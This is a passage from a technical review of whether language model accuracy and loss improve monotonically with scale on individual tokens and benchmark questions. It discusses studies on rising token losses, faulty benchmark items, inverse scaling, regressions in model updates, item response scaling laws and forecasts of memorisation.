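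For real text, the simple form of the theory predicts that the loss on each token drops sharply at one model size. Michaud and colleagues tested this on about 10 million tokens with seven Pythia models, the largest about 340 times the size of the smallest. They found some sharp drops, but on most tokens the loss fell at several sizes.

Michaud and colleagues explain this by proposing that most tokens depend on several quanta. That keeps the theory consistent with the results but makes it much harder to test, because a token with enough quanta can have almost any smooth falling curve. They acknowledge that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so even the sharp drops could be noise.

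More direct evidence for quanta is limited. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's parameters would have to change for it to predict each token better, and treated every group as a quantum. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank as a power law with exponent 1.08. They measured an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory and with many other theories.

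Improvement at several sizes is hard to reconcile with one sigmoid per token. Part of the difference may come from the range of models, since Wang and colleagues' largest model used only 12 times as much compute per token as their smallest. A token that improves in three stages over a 340-fold range might show only one of those stages over a 12-fold range.

### Tokens on which the loss rises

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, counted the tokens whose loss rose during training. They trained an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion training tokens. They fitted a straight line to each held-out token's losses and classed the token as falling or rising if the line fell or rose by more than 0.2. They divided the rest by whether their final loss was above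 or below average.

| Loss on the token | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Falls | 26% |
| Stays low | 51% |
| Stays high | 11% |
| Rises | 12% |

A rise of 0.2 in loss means that the model's probability for the token has dropped by 18%. The share of tokens in the rising group, 12%, is large but not corrected for chance. With 16 measurements per token, random fluctuations of about 0.21 around a constant loss would put 12% of tokens in that group, and Lin and colleagues note that many losses fluctuated strongly. The model was also moving from general text to mathematics, which could make it worse at some things it had learned before. For both reasons, 12% is not a good estimate of the share of tokens whose loss rises in ordinary training.

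Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied much larger models, using saved copies of Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and about 100,000 tokens from books. They classified a token as rising or falling if a straight line fitted to its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) had a statistically significant slope. They found rising tokens at every size, although fewer as training went on. They could not classify about 40% of tokens, mostly because the curves were too irregular.

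In their most interesting result, Xia and colleagues took the tokens whose perplexity was rising in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training, and found that average perplexity on these tokens first rose and then fell in larger models. They chose the tokens because perplexity rose in the smaller model, so that rise is partly guaranteed. They did not use the larger models to choose the tokens, so the rise there is evidence that models of different sizes have trouble with the same tokens. The later fall suggests that a larger model can recover from a rise in perplexity when a smaller one does not.

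Xia and colleagues also plotted perplexity on groups of tokens against overall validation perplexity, much as in an accuracy profile. The curves for different model sizes largely coincided, so a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly make similar predictions when their overall perplexity is the same, at least for groups of tokens.

The best evidence that these rises are not accidents of single training runs comes from *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023). They trained a model with 124 million parameters from five seeds, each with its own order of the data, and recorded the loss on a million held-out tokens at 222 stages of training. To measure forgetting, they smoothed each curve and added up all its rises, which is the non-monotonicity score applied to loss instead of accuracy.

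The measure had a correlation of 0.79 between runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Sudden rises often came at the same stage in all five runs, so neither an unlucky seed nor an odd batch of training data can explain them. At this model size, token loss is therefore not monotone on some examples, even after averaging over seeds.

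Some of the rises are large and temporary. Chang and colleagues selected 269 tokens that were in both the top 5% for forgetting and the lowest 5% for final loss. For 92% of them, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits, cutting the token's probability by a factor of more than 5.6, and later came back down. Someone comparing only two saved copies of the model could easily miss such a rise or mistake it for a permanent one.

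The order in which language models learn may explain many of the rises. After about 1,000 steps, Chang and colleagues' models mostly predicted tokens by their overall frequency. Later, their predictions resembled those based on counts of two-token sequences, then three, four and five. Each stage improves predictions on average but can worsen them for tokens that are exceptions to the newly learned pattern, such as the penguins in the example of birds that fly. In line with this, forgetting was greatest on tokens that were unlikely given the four before them. But frequency, context and part of speech together accounted for only 27% of the variation in forgetting, and Xia and colleagues found no common feature in their rising tokens.

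Nobody has yet made such a seed-by-seed comparison on a large scale. Wang and colleagues had three runs for a few tokens, and the OPT, Pythia and *Rho-1* results come from one run per setting. Five seeds of a small model can show that rises recur, but not how common they are in the models people use.

### Token loss and right answers

The loss on a token can rise even when the model's prediction improves. Suppose that "however" is the next word in one out of five texts that begin in a certain way. A half-trained model gives it a probability of 40%, and a fully trained one gives it 20%, which is the best prediction possible from the context alone. In the texts where "however" does come next, the loss still rises from 0.92 to 1.61. Chang and colleagues make the same point about their measure of forgetting. Accuracy monotonicity and the pointwise scaling law both require one correct answer per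 input, which most positions in a text do not have.

Xia and colleagues produced an extreme case of this. They first looked for text that larger models predict worse, but larger models had a lower loss even on random words and on wrong answers to test questions. They then generated text by choosing words that were more probable under a small model than under a large one. The result was grammatical but odd, as in "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". All the models at first got better at predicting such text, but with more training the larger ones got worse, which is hardly a fault since people seldom write such sentences.

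Loss and accuracy can also move in opposite directions when there is only one right answer. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while the probability of the next most likely token rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model's first choice changes from right to wrong. The loss can also rise while the first choice stays right, as when the probability of the right token falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and no other token's probability exceeds 0.3.

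Much of the average loss comes from tokens that the model would get wrong. Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, which correspond to probabilities between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. Raising a token's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 lowers its loss by 3.0 nats, well above the median drop that Wang and colleagues measured, but the model would still almost always choose another token.

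The arithmetic task avoids these problems because each expression has one correct answer, a number from 0 to 22. Accuracy on this task improved in the same order as loss, first on short expressions and later on long ones. For ordinary text, researchers could record whether each checkpoint's top prediction was the actual token, counting only positions where the context determines the answer, such as the result of a calculation or a name that appeared earlier. With several training seeds, the same checkpoints would give pointwise accuracies as well as losses.

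## Question-by-question records of released models

Nearly all benchmark questions have one correct answer, so they avoid the main difficulty with tokens. Answers from many models are also already available. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million graded responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Ordering the models from weakest to strongest gives a rough accuracy profile for each question. This requires no training and covers models far larger than any that researchers have trained repeatedly for this purpose.

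Comparing released models question by question has two weaknesses. The models differ in architecture, training data and fine-tuning as well as in the training resource, so any of these could have caused a fall in accuracy. Each model also comes from a single training run. Asking it the same question many times doesn't show how models trained from other seeds would have answered, and earlier experiments found that two models trained with the same recipe can disagree on a tenth of a test. The records can therefore show that stronger models fail certain questions, but they can rarely show that more training caused the failure.

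### Questions that stay wrong

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*. The models come from five series in two families, InternVL and QwenVL, and their language components have roughly 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers also varied image size, which changes the number of visual tokens (the pieces into which a model divides an image). For each question and series, they collected the answers at all model and image sizes into a history, for a total of 19,890 histories.

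In 30.7% of the histories, average accuracy over all sizes was below 20%. Among those with enough data for a closer check, 85.3% were still below 20% in the quarter of settings with the most compute, and only 6.6% had reached 50%. The same questions tended to be hard across the series, since 18% of all questions fell in the low group in all five.

The averages look more hopeful. For each of 40 combinations of series and task, Zhao and colleagues fitted a law with one term for model size, one for visual tokens and an error floor. The fitted floor was 1% or less in 26 of them, so the average error in those cases appears to be heading almost to zero.

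Questions that models keep getting wrong as they grow are evidence against a shared power-law bound on error. For the InternVL models, the median exponent for model size was 0.19. With that exponent, a bound that equals 1 at 1 billion parameters falls to 0.5 at 38 billion, the largest InternVL size, so any question the largest model gets wrong violates it. Doubling C would make the bound hold, as a large enough C always does over a finite range, but the bound would then allow any error at every size tested.

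The evidence against accuracy monotonicity is much weaker, because accuracy cannot fall on a question that is always answered wrong. The probability that a model gives to the correct option can still change. Between the quarter of settings with the least compute and the quarter with the most, this probability rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1% of the low histories and fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8%. Losses were nearly as common as gains, so both could easily come from quirks of individual models. A fall from 0.15 to 0.08, for example, would also usually leave accuracy unchanged. A better test would find the questions with losses in three of the series and check whether the other two series also have losses on them.

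The resources in this study also differ from those that most scaling laws describe. Zhao and colleagues varied model size and the number of visual tokens, not the amount of training data, and the larger models in a series often have a different vision encoder, different data and a different training recipe. Extra visual tokens leave the model unchanged but give it a more detailed version of the image, which is strictly a different input.

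Extra input can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its average accuracy. In *Stable Curves, Unstable Items*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave video models more frames from each video without changing the models themselves. Across four models and four sets of questions, 12.5% to 25.5% of questions were answered correctly with fewer frames (or none) but incorrectly with more. When one model went from 128 to 256 frames on a 786-question test, 23 of its correct answers became wrong and 18 of its wrong answers became correct.

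Much of this may be luck in which frames the model sees. When the same model saw 64 frames chosen at random instead of evenly spaced, it got 18 questions wrong that it had answered correctly and 19 right that it had missed, about as many changes as doubling the number of frames caused. Some of the lost answers were also lucky guesses to begin with. On the same test, the model answered 5.0% to 7.3% of questions correctly from the text alone but incorrectly once it saw the video.

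### Questions on which better models do worse

Item discrimination is a standard measure in school exam design of whether better candidates do better on a given question. It is the correlation, across test takers, between success on that question and the total score on all the others. If accuracy on a question never falls as the score on the rest rises, this correlation cannot be negative, so a negative value that is not due to sampling noise means that accuracy falls somewhere. A positive value does not rule out a fall. If accuracy climbs from 0.1 among the weakest models to 0.9 and then drops to 0.7 among the strongest, discrimination can still be positive.

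*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calculates discrimination for 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, using 66 models released before November 2023. Question 496 has a discrimination of 0.84, and accuracy on it rises with a model's score on the other questions. Questions 55 and 374 have values near zero or below, and some models that did well on the other questions did worse on these than weaker models did.

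Single cases like these need caution. The curves divide the 66 models into six groups of 11, so one model's answer changes a group's accuracy by nine percentage points. For a question unrelated to the rest of the test, 66 independent models would give a correlation between about −0.24 and 0.24 in 95% of cases. The real range is probably wider, because many models share training data or were built from one another. No single company seems to be responsible for the pattern, since leaving out each developer's models in turn barely changed the estimates on a harder version of the test.

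Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found much larger disagreements among 1,348 models that had answered 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models gave 3,253 and 3,239 right answers, a difference of 14. On 2,158 questions, one model was right and the other was wrong. The higher-scoring model was right on 1,086 of these and wrong on 1,072.

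Three other models show one way in which this happens. The table gives their results on a single task with yes-or-no answers.

| Model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 48.8% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51.2% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 91.6% |

Replacing BgGPT with Hebrew-Gemma would raise accuracy by 2.4 points, but Hebrew-Gemma gets wrong every question that BgGPT got right. Replacing BgGPT with calme would nearly double accuracy, but calme gets 11 of those questions wrong. BgGPT's record is exactly what a model that always answers "Yes" would have, so its correct answers to those 11 were probably default guesses. The learner in the signal example loses accuracy in the same way when it gives up a default guess that happened to be right.

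These patterns matter for the usual statistical models of test answers, which researchers also use to forecast them. Like the skill model, they give each language model a single ability and so build in a form of monotonicity. Luo and colleagues relax this by placing models and questions on a two-dimensional map and setting

log-odds of a right answer = θ + β − distance on the map,

where θ is the language model's overall ability and β is how easy the question is. A weaker model can then have the better chance on questions close to it. In a test on 100 of the models, the map improved predictions of withheld answers, lowering the average log loss from 0.354 to 0.332. It did so even after the researchers had allowed for each model's leaning towards particular answers in each task. One ranking of models is therefore not quite enough to describe who gets what right. This does not contradict accuracy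 monotonicity, which concerns a single recipe.

### Faulty questions

The main reply to such cases is that questions on which better models do worse are often faulty. A wrong answer key lowers a better model's score, as wrong labels do for photographs, and ambiguous wording can too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes a safety question that uses "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote a story about actual birds scored higher.

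Automatic grading adds more errors. On one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, rose from third-to-last to second on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised.

One method for finding faulty questions is based on the assumption that each model has a single ability and that its chance of answering any valid question correctly rises with that ability. Two quantities that both rise with ability cannot be negatively correlated across models, so a question that correlates negatively with the others is suspect. Reviewers with relevant knowledge examined the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% had a clear fault.

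That success rate is high, but it is the best of nine, and the reviewers apparently looked only at suspicious questions. Faults are common in some benchmarks. In a separate review of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. A blind review that mixed suspicious questions with ordinary ones would show how much the correlation helps reviewers find faults.

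The method also risks circular reasoning, because its assumption is close to accuracy monotonicity. Deleting every question with a negative correlation would leave a benchmark on which better models rarely did worse, whether or not the deleted questions were faulty. Only the reviewers' independent judgement prevents this. Truong and colleagues show that a valid question can correlate negatively with others if models have several skills. In their approximation, this cannot happen if the skills tend to rise together and every question rewards all the skills it involves. It can happen if models strong in one skill tend to be weak in another, or if a skill that helps on most questions leads models to wrong answers on this one.

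Faults in the questions also explain some of the failures that all models share. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from five developers 23,250 questions about images. For 695 of the questions, no model ever gave a correct answer, and a manual check found that 27.8% of those were defective. In a wider review, they first removed questions that models could answer without the image and questions that nearly every model got right. Human experts then confirmed faults in 1,569 of the remaining 8,831, or 18%.

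The reviewers found no fault in most of the questions that every model got wrong. If the share of faulty questions were similar in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which is only a guess because the benchmarks differ, removing them would shrink the low group from 31% of histories to about 22%. That would still be far too many for a useful shared bound on error.

Once faulty questions are set aside, fewer apparent violations of accuracy monotonicity remain, and they are harder to count. Even among the most suspicious questions on the worst affected benchmark, 16% had no clear fault. In a blind check in 2021, Zhong and colleagues found correct labels on two thirds of the sharpest declines in their main task. Some declines are mistakes on sound questions. Sheng and Lu give an example in which Judy teaches 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15. Qwen2.5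 correctly answered $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, the result of counting one weekday instead of five. The question is clear and the answer key is right, but one trained copy of each model is not enough to tell whether the newer training recipe is worse at this question.

### Whole tasks that got worse with scale

A fault in one question cannot explain a decline in accuracy across a whole task, and such a decline, if real and within one recipe, breaks accuracy monotonicity. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find tasks that show this decline, with a top prize of $100,000. Entrants had to submit a set of questions, an argument for why the task mattered and graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none won a higher prize.

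In one of these tasks, Redefine, a typical question tells the model to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1107 and answers 1. A model too weak to add is less likely to make this mistake.

The organisers tested the winning tasks on several separately trained series of models, with up to 280 billion parameters. This partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs, since an unlucky seed is unlikely to produce the same decline in several series. The contest does not measure how common such tasks are, because entrants searched for them.

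Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Accuracy kept falling with size on only four of the eleven tasks (one of them used loss instead of accuracy). It fell and then rose again on six tasks, and rose throughout on one.

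Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor, a different task that looks like the intended one, such as doing the addition. Small models can do neither task and guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large ones learn to ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly, but it fits their finding that the accuracy curves for the four declining tasks became flat or U-shaped when they put one worked example in front of each question.

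A U-shaped curve violates accuracy monotonicity but is compatible with eventual monotonicity, which allows early declines. Recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest. These results from 2022 and earlier are evidence that broad declines can happen as models grow, but not that current models fail the same tasks.

### Answers lost in updates

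Question-by-question records are most useful in practice for checking which correct answers users lose when a developer replaces a model. A small gain in accuracy can hide many such losses. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them when the overall gain was smaller. Llama 2 scored only 0.2 points higher than Llama 1 on a multiple-choice test, but 10.3% of the questions went from right to wrong. Between two versions of Microsoft's Phi, accuracy on another test rose by 8.3 points, and only 3.1% of the questions did.

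Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence explained only some of the correct answers lost across several updates of small open models, and a smaller share on harder tasks. On a set of 500 programming problems, the old models solved between 121 and 296, and each new model failed 17 to 40 of those its predecessor had solved. These counts come from one answer per model to each problem.

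In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models each of 900 questions 50 times, so that results would not depend on the luck of a single answer. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The table gives the results for the two successive updates on graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) and following precise instructions (IFBench).

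| Update | Benchmark | Change in average accuracy | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
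| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update reliably lowered accuracy on some questions, including updates that raised the average. To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled the two models' answers to each question, randomly reassigned them to the two models, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Random reassignment produced no reliable changes, so chance variation in the sampled answers cannot explain the changes in the table.

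The percentages would be lower on many familiar benchmarks. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models got right only some of the time, and rejected better-known ones, such as MMLU-Pro, that had too few such questions. The scoring rules also matter, since the 3.9-point fall on IFBench shrank to 0.04 points when the grader ignored small differences in formatting. The fall still matters for a program that needs an exact format, but it is not a loss of knowledge or reasoning.

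The prompt can affect the losses from an update as much as the model does. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 lost 4.8% of judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another. When a new version was a clear improvement, going back to the old one could lose many more judgements than the update had.

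Whether a lost answer comes from the recipe or the seed matters for accuracy monotonicity, though not for users, since the developer releases only one copy of the model. Developers seldom publish enough about their recipes to show whether an update even counts as more training. Comparing one model before and after further training comes closer to the definition. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) does this for post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, by counting right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right. Post-training a base model brought moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, with low to moderate losses overall. Repeating the post-training from several seeds would show which losses recur.

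## Forecasting performance on single examples

Whether accuracy on an example rises with training is a separate question from whether its course can be predicted from smaller models. In the example of birds that fly, accuracy on penguins falls after the first observation and later recovers, but anyone who knows how common penguins are can calculate the whole curve. Although the memorising learner never gets worse on any example, nobody can tell when it will get an example right without knowing that example's frequency.

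Chance limits any forecast of a single answer. If pointwise accuracy on a question is 0.7, the best forecast is "right", and it fails for 30% of seeds. By Zhong and colleagues' figures for BERT-Large on MNLI, a forecaster who knew only the model's overall accuracy of 83.9% would have a mean squared error of 0.135 on single answers, and one who knew every pointwise accuracy exactly would still have an error of 0.05. Good forecasts could close most of that gap, but extending each example's recent trend would help little, since the momentum between model sizes was weak.

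### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, a statistical method from school and admissions testing, offers an explicit formula for single questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combine it with scaling laws. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty z and a discrimination d. The predicted success is

σ(d · (θ − z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

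The curve is close to the one in the skill-against-difficulty theorem, but d sets a separate slope for each question. Truong and colleagues found that ability θ grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute C, so θ = a · log C + b, where a and b depend on the training recipe.

Suppose ability is −1 at 10^18 operations of compute and rises by 1 with every tenfold increase. For a question with difficulty z = 0.5 and discrimination d = 2, the predicted probability of success at 10^18 operations is σ(2 · (−1.5)) = σ(−3) = 0.05. It rises to σ(−1) = 0.27 at 10^19 and σ(1) = 0.73 at 10^20. The table adds two questions with the same difficulty but different discriminations.

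| Discrimination | 10^18 operations | 10^19 operations | 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

If p is the predicted success, its slope against log C is a · d · p · (1 − p). The last two factors are always positive, so when compute raises ability, the sign of d determines whether predicted success rises or falls. Positive discriminations therefore build monotonicity into the model. The simpler version of the method gives every question a discrimination of 1, so no data could make it predict a decline. With a negative discrimination, predicted success falls at every scale. The formula therefore cannot describe a question on which accuracy falls and later recovers, as it did on several tasks with the PaLM models.

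The formula also implies a pointwise scaling law on any finite benchmark whose discriminations are all positive. Because 1 − σ(x) is less than e^(−x), and with natural logarithms,

error < e^(d · (z − b)) · C^(−a·d).

Each question has its own power-law bound with exponent a · d, and a shared bound with the smallest exponent and the largest constant covers them all. In the table, the exponent is 0.87 for the first question and 0.22 for the second. A single question with a discrimination near zero would bring the shared exponent close to zero and make the shared bound almost useless.

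### What the item response study tested

Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints from a public collection of training runs, which covered 25 mixtures of training data and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The models had answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. The formula uses about 82,000 numbers to describe the resulting 249 million or so pairs of checkpoint and question. They estimated the questions' difficulties and discriminations from five of the data mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated abilities from only 50 questions per benchmark.

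The main test used smaller models to predict which of two data mixtures would give the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. The method matched the best ordinary scaling law on three benchmarks and beat it on four. On the remaining three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) it yielded no usable trend, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the questions being too similar in difficulty and discrimination. In a second test, they estimated abilities from the easier half of a benchmark and used them to predict the average curve for the harder half, usually with small errors.

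Both tests concern benchmark totals. For single questions, Truong and colleagues report only the correlation between predicted and observed success on each benchmark, and plot one randomly chosen question from each. The correlations are strong, but this could be mostly because some questions are easy for nearly every model and others are hard. Predicting each question's average success over all models would also produce a strong correlation, without forecasting any change. The typical error on a question, and the number of questions on which success fell as compute increased, would be much more informative.

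The method also needs questions that other models have already answered. Truong and colleagues call this a limitation compared with ordinary power laws, which can extrapolate beyond the models used to fit them. The method is useful for measuring a new model with few questions, but so far it provides little evidence for accuracy monotonicity or the pointwise scaling law.

### Why the wrong options matter

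In the main version of the method, "success" is the probability that a model gives to the text of the right option, adjusted for length. Accuracy is harder to forecast. To find out why, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores and their training compute.

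On a benchmark of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right option. Only about 40% did when the score was the right option's share of the total probability on all the options. The correlations were weaker still when answers were scored only as right or wrong.

Suppose the right option among four has a share of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.6. A share above one half guarantees a right answer, a share below one quarter guarantees a wrong one, and between those values the result depends on how the rest is divided. Schaeffer and colleagues found that probability usually rose with compute on both the right and wrong options, and that for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could differ by several orders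 of magnitude between questions and models. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

A question can be easy to forecast even if accuracy on it correlates weakly with compute. If every model so far has got it right, accuracy doesn't vary with compute, but the next model will probably get it right too. Forecasting is hard when models score the right option and a rival about equally.

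### Fitting a curve to each question

When models write their own answers, researchers can measure the success rate on each question by sampling many times. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of such rates. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI registered predictions for a benchmark of programming problems, based on the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

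*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fitted a separate curve to each question. Small models almost never solve hard questions, so the researchers kept sampling until one or two answers were correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. They assumed a success rate of e^(−c · N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α depend on the question. They fitted the curves using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, then averaged the curves to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. The table compares this method with fitting one curve to the whole test, for two series of models trained on different data.

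| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Film titles from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The separate curves gave a more accurate total on three of the four tests, but the forecasts covered only a 1.6-fold increase in parameters. Hu and colleagues also mention that some questions did not follow the formula, and an accurate total does not show how many.

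Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model from eight smaller ones in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. They sampled 100 answers to each question from the small models and grouped questions whose success rates changed similarly with model size. Grouping helps because the success rate at the average loss differs from the average success rate. For example, two questions with losses of 0.1 and 4 have success rates of 0.90 and 0.02, which average 0.46, but their average loss of 2.05 corresponds to a success rate of only 0.13.

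Xu and colleagues then discarded groups without a clear upward trend, extrapolated the others, and used a curve calibrated on existing models to estimate the full score from these extrapolations. Across eight benchmarks, the average error was 1.55 percentage points. The groups they kept contained 94% of the questions in one benchmark of academic knowledge, but only 53% of those in BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Hard still had the smallest error, 0.47 points, even though the method made no direct forecast for nearly half its questions.

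According to Xu and colleagues, success rates rose steadily with model size on most questions. This gives accuracy monotonicity some support, but they do not say how many questions were exceptions or compare that number with what would be expected by chance. Their groups also worked less well for a model with a different design, with an average error of 3.11 points and a maximum of 8.11. Comparing the forecast for each question with the 70-billion-parameter model's actual success rate on it would be a far more demanding test than comparing totals.

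### Which sequences a larger model memorises

Research on memorisation scores forecasts on individual examples. Developers want to know in advance whether a model will reproduce private information from its training data. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested whether the sequences memorised by smaller Pythia models predict which ones the largest, with 12 billion parameters, will memorise. They counted a sequence as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They scored the predictions by precision, the share of the smaller model's memorised sequences that the largest also memorised, and recall, the share of the largest model's memorised sequences that the smaller one had also memorised.

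| Parameters of smaller model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

Precision is almost a test of monotonicity, because it is the share of a smaller model's memorised sequences that the largest model also memorised. The largest model failed to reproduce only 4.4% of the sequences that the smallest had memorised, and some of those failures may be due to chance, since there was only one run per size. Recall is the share of the largest model's memorised sequences that a smaller model also memorised, and for the smallest model it was only one fifth. Here performance rose on most examples, but the smaller models' results did not show which new ones the larger model would get right.

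Recall was low partly because the smallest model memorised far fewer sequences than the largest. The two percentages together imply that it memorised only 21% as many, so its recall could not have exceeded 21%. In a yes-or-no record, a sequence that the small model almost memorised looks the same as one it was far from memorising, so the small model's probability for each sequence might give better forecasts.

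Partly trained copies of the largest model had the same problem. After 16% of training, the model had memorised half of the early sequences it would reproduce at the end. Recall reached 92% only after 86% of training, when stopping the run would save little compute. Biderman and colleagues concluded that reliable forecasts need a sizable fraction of the full model's training compute.

Results for fine-tuning are more encouraging. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses several signals from the pretrained model, including how easily the model fits each sequence. The classifier learns from one fine-tuning run, then predicts which sequences the model will memorise in new runs on other data. In most cases its AUC was at least 0.9. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen memorised sequence higher than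 a randomly chosen unmemorised one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the sequences with the highest predicted risk substantially reduced memorisation and hardly affected the model's usefulness. This problem is easier than Biderman and colleagues', because the forecaster can examine the model itself before fine-tuning instead of relying on a smaller one.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

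A forecaster can also base a prediction on the content of a question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, where 0 means no demand. The scales include logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. For example, a puzzle about what someone falsely believes may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A further rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

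For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. The table compares the classifiers' average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate models, with that of a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the question's text.

| Questions to predict | Classifier using demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
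|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | sharply lower |

A benchmark average alone gives an AUC of 0.5, because it assigns the same chance of success to every question. The ratings do much better, and probably better than people. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, cite an experiment in which people predicting GPT-4's success only marginally beat random guessing. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes earlier work in which a small language model identified almost half of a larger model's failures before anyone ran the larger one.

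A predictor with an AUC of 0.84 still makes many mistakes. OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of Zhou and colleagues' questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would be right equally often. The ratings are more useful for identifying the questions o1 was most likely to get wrong.

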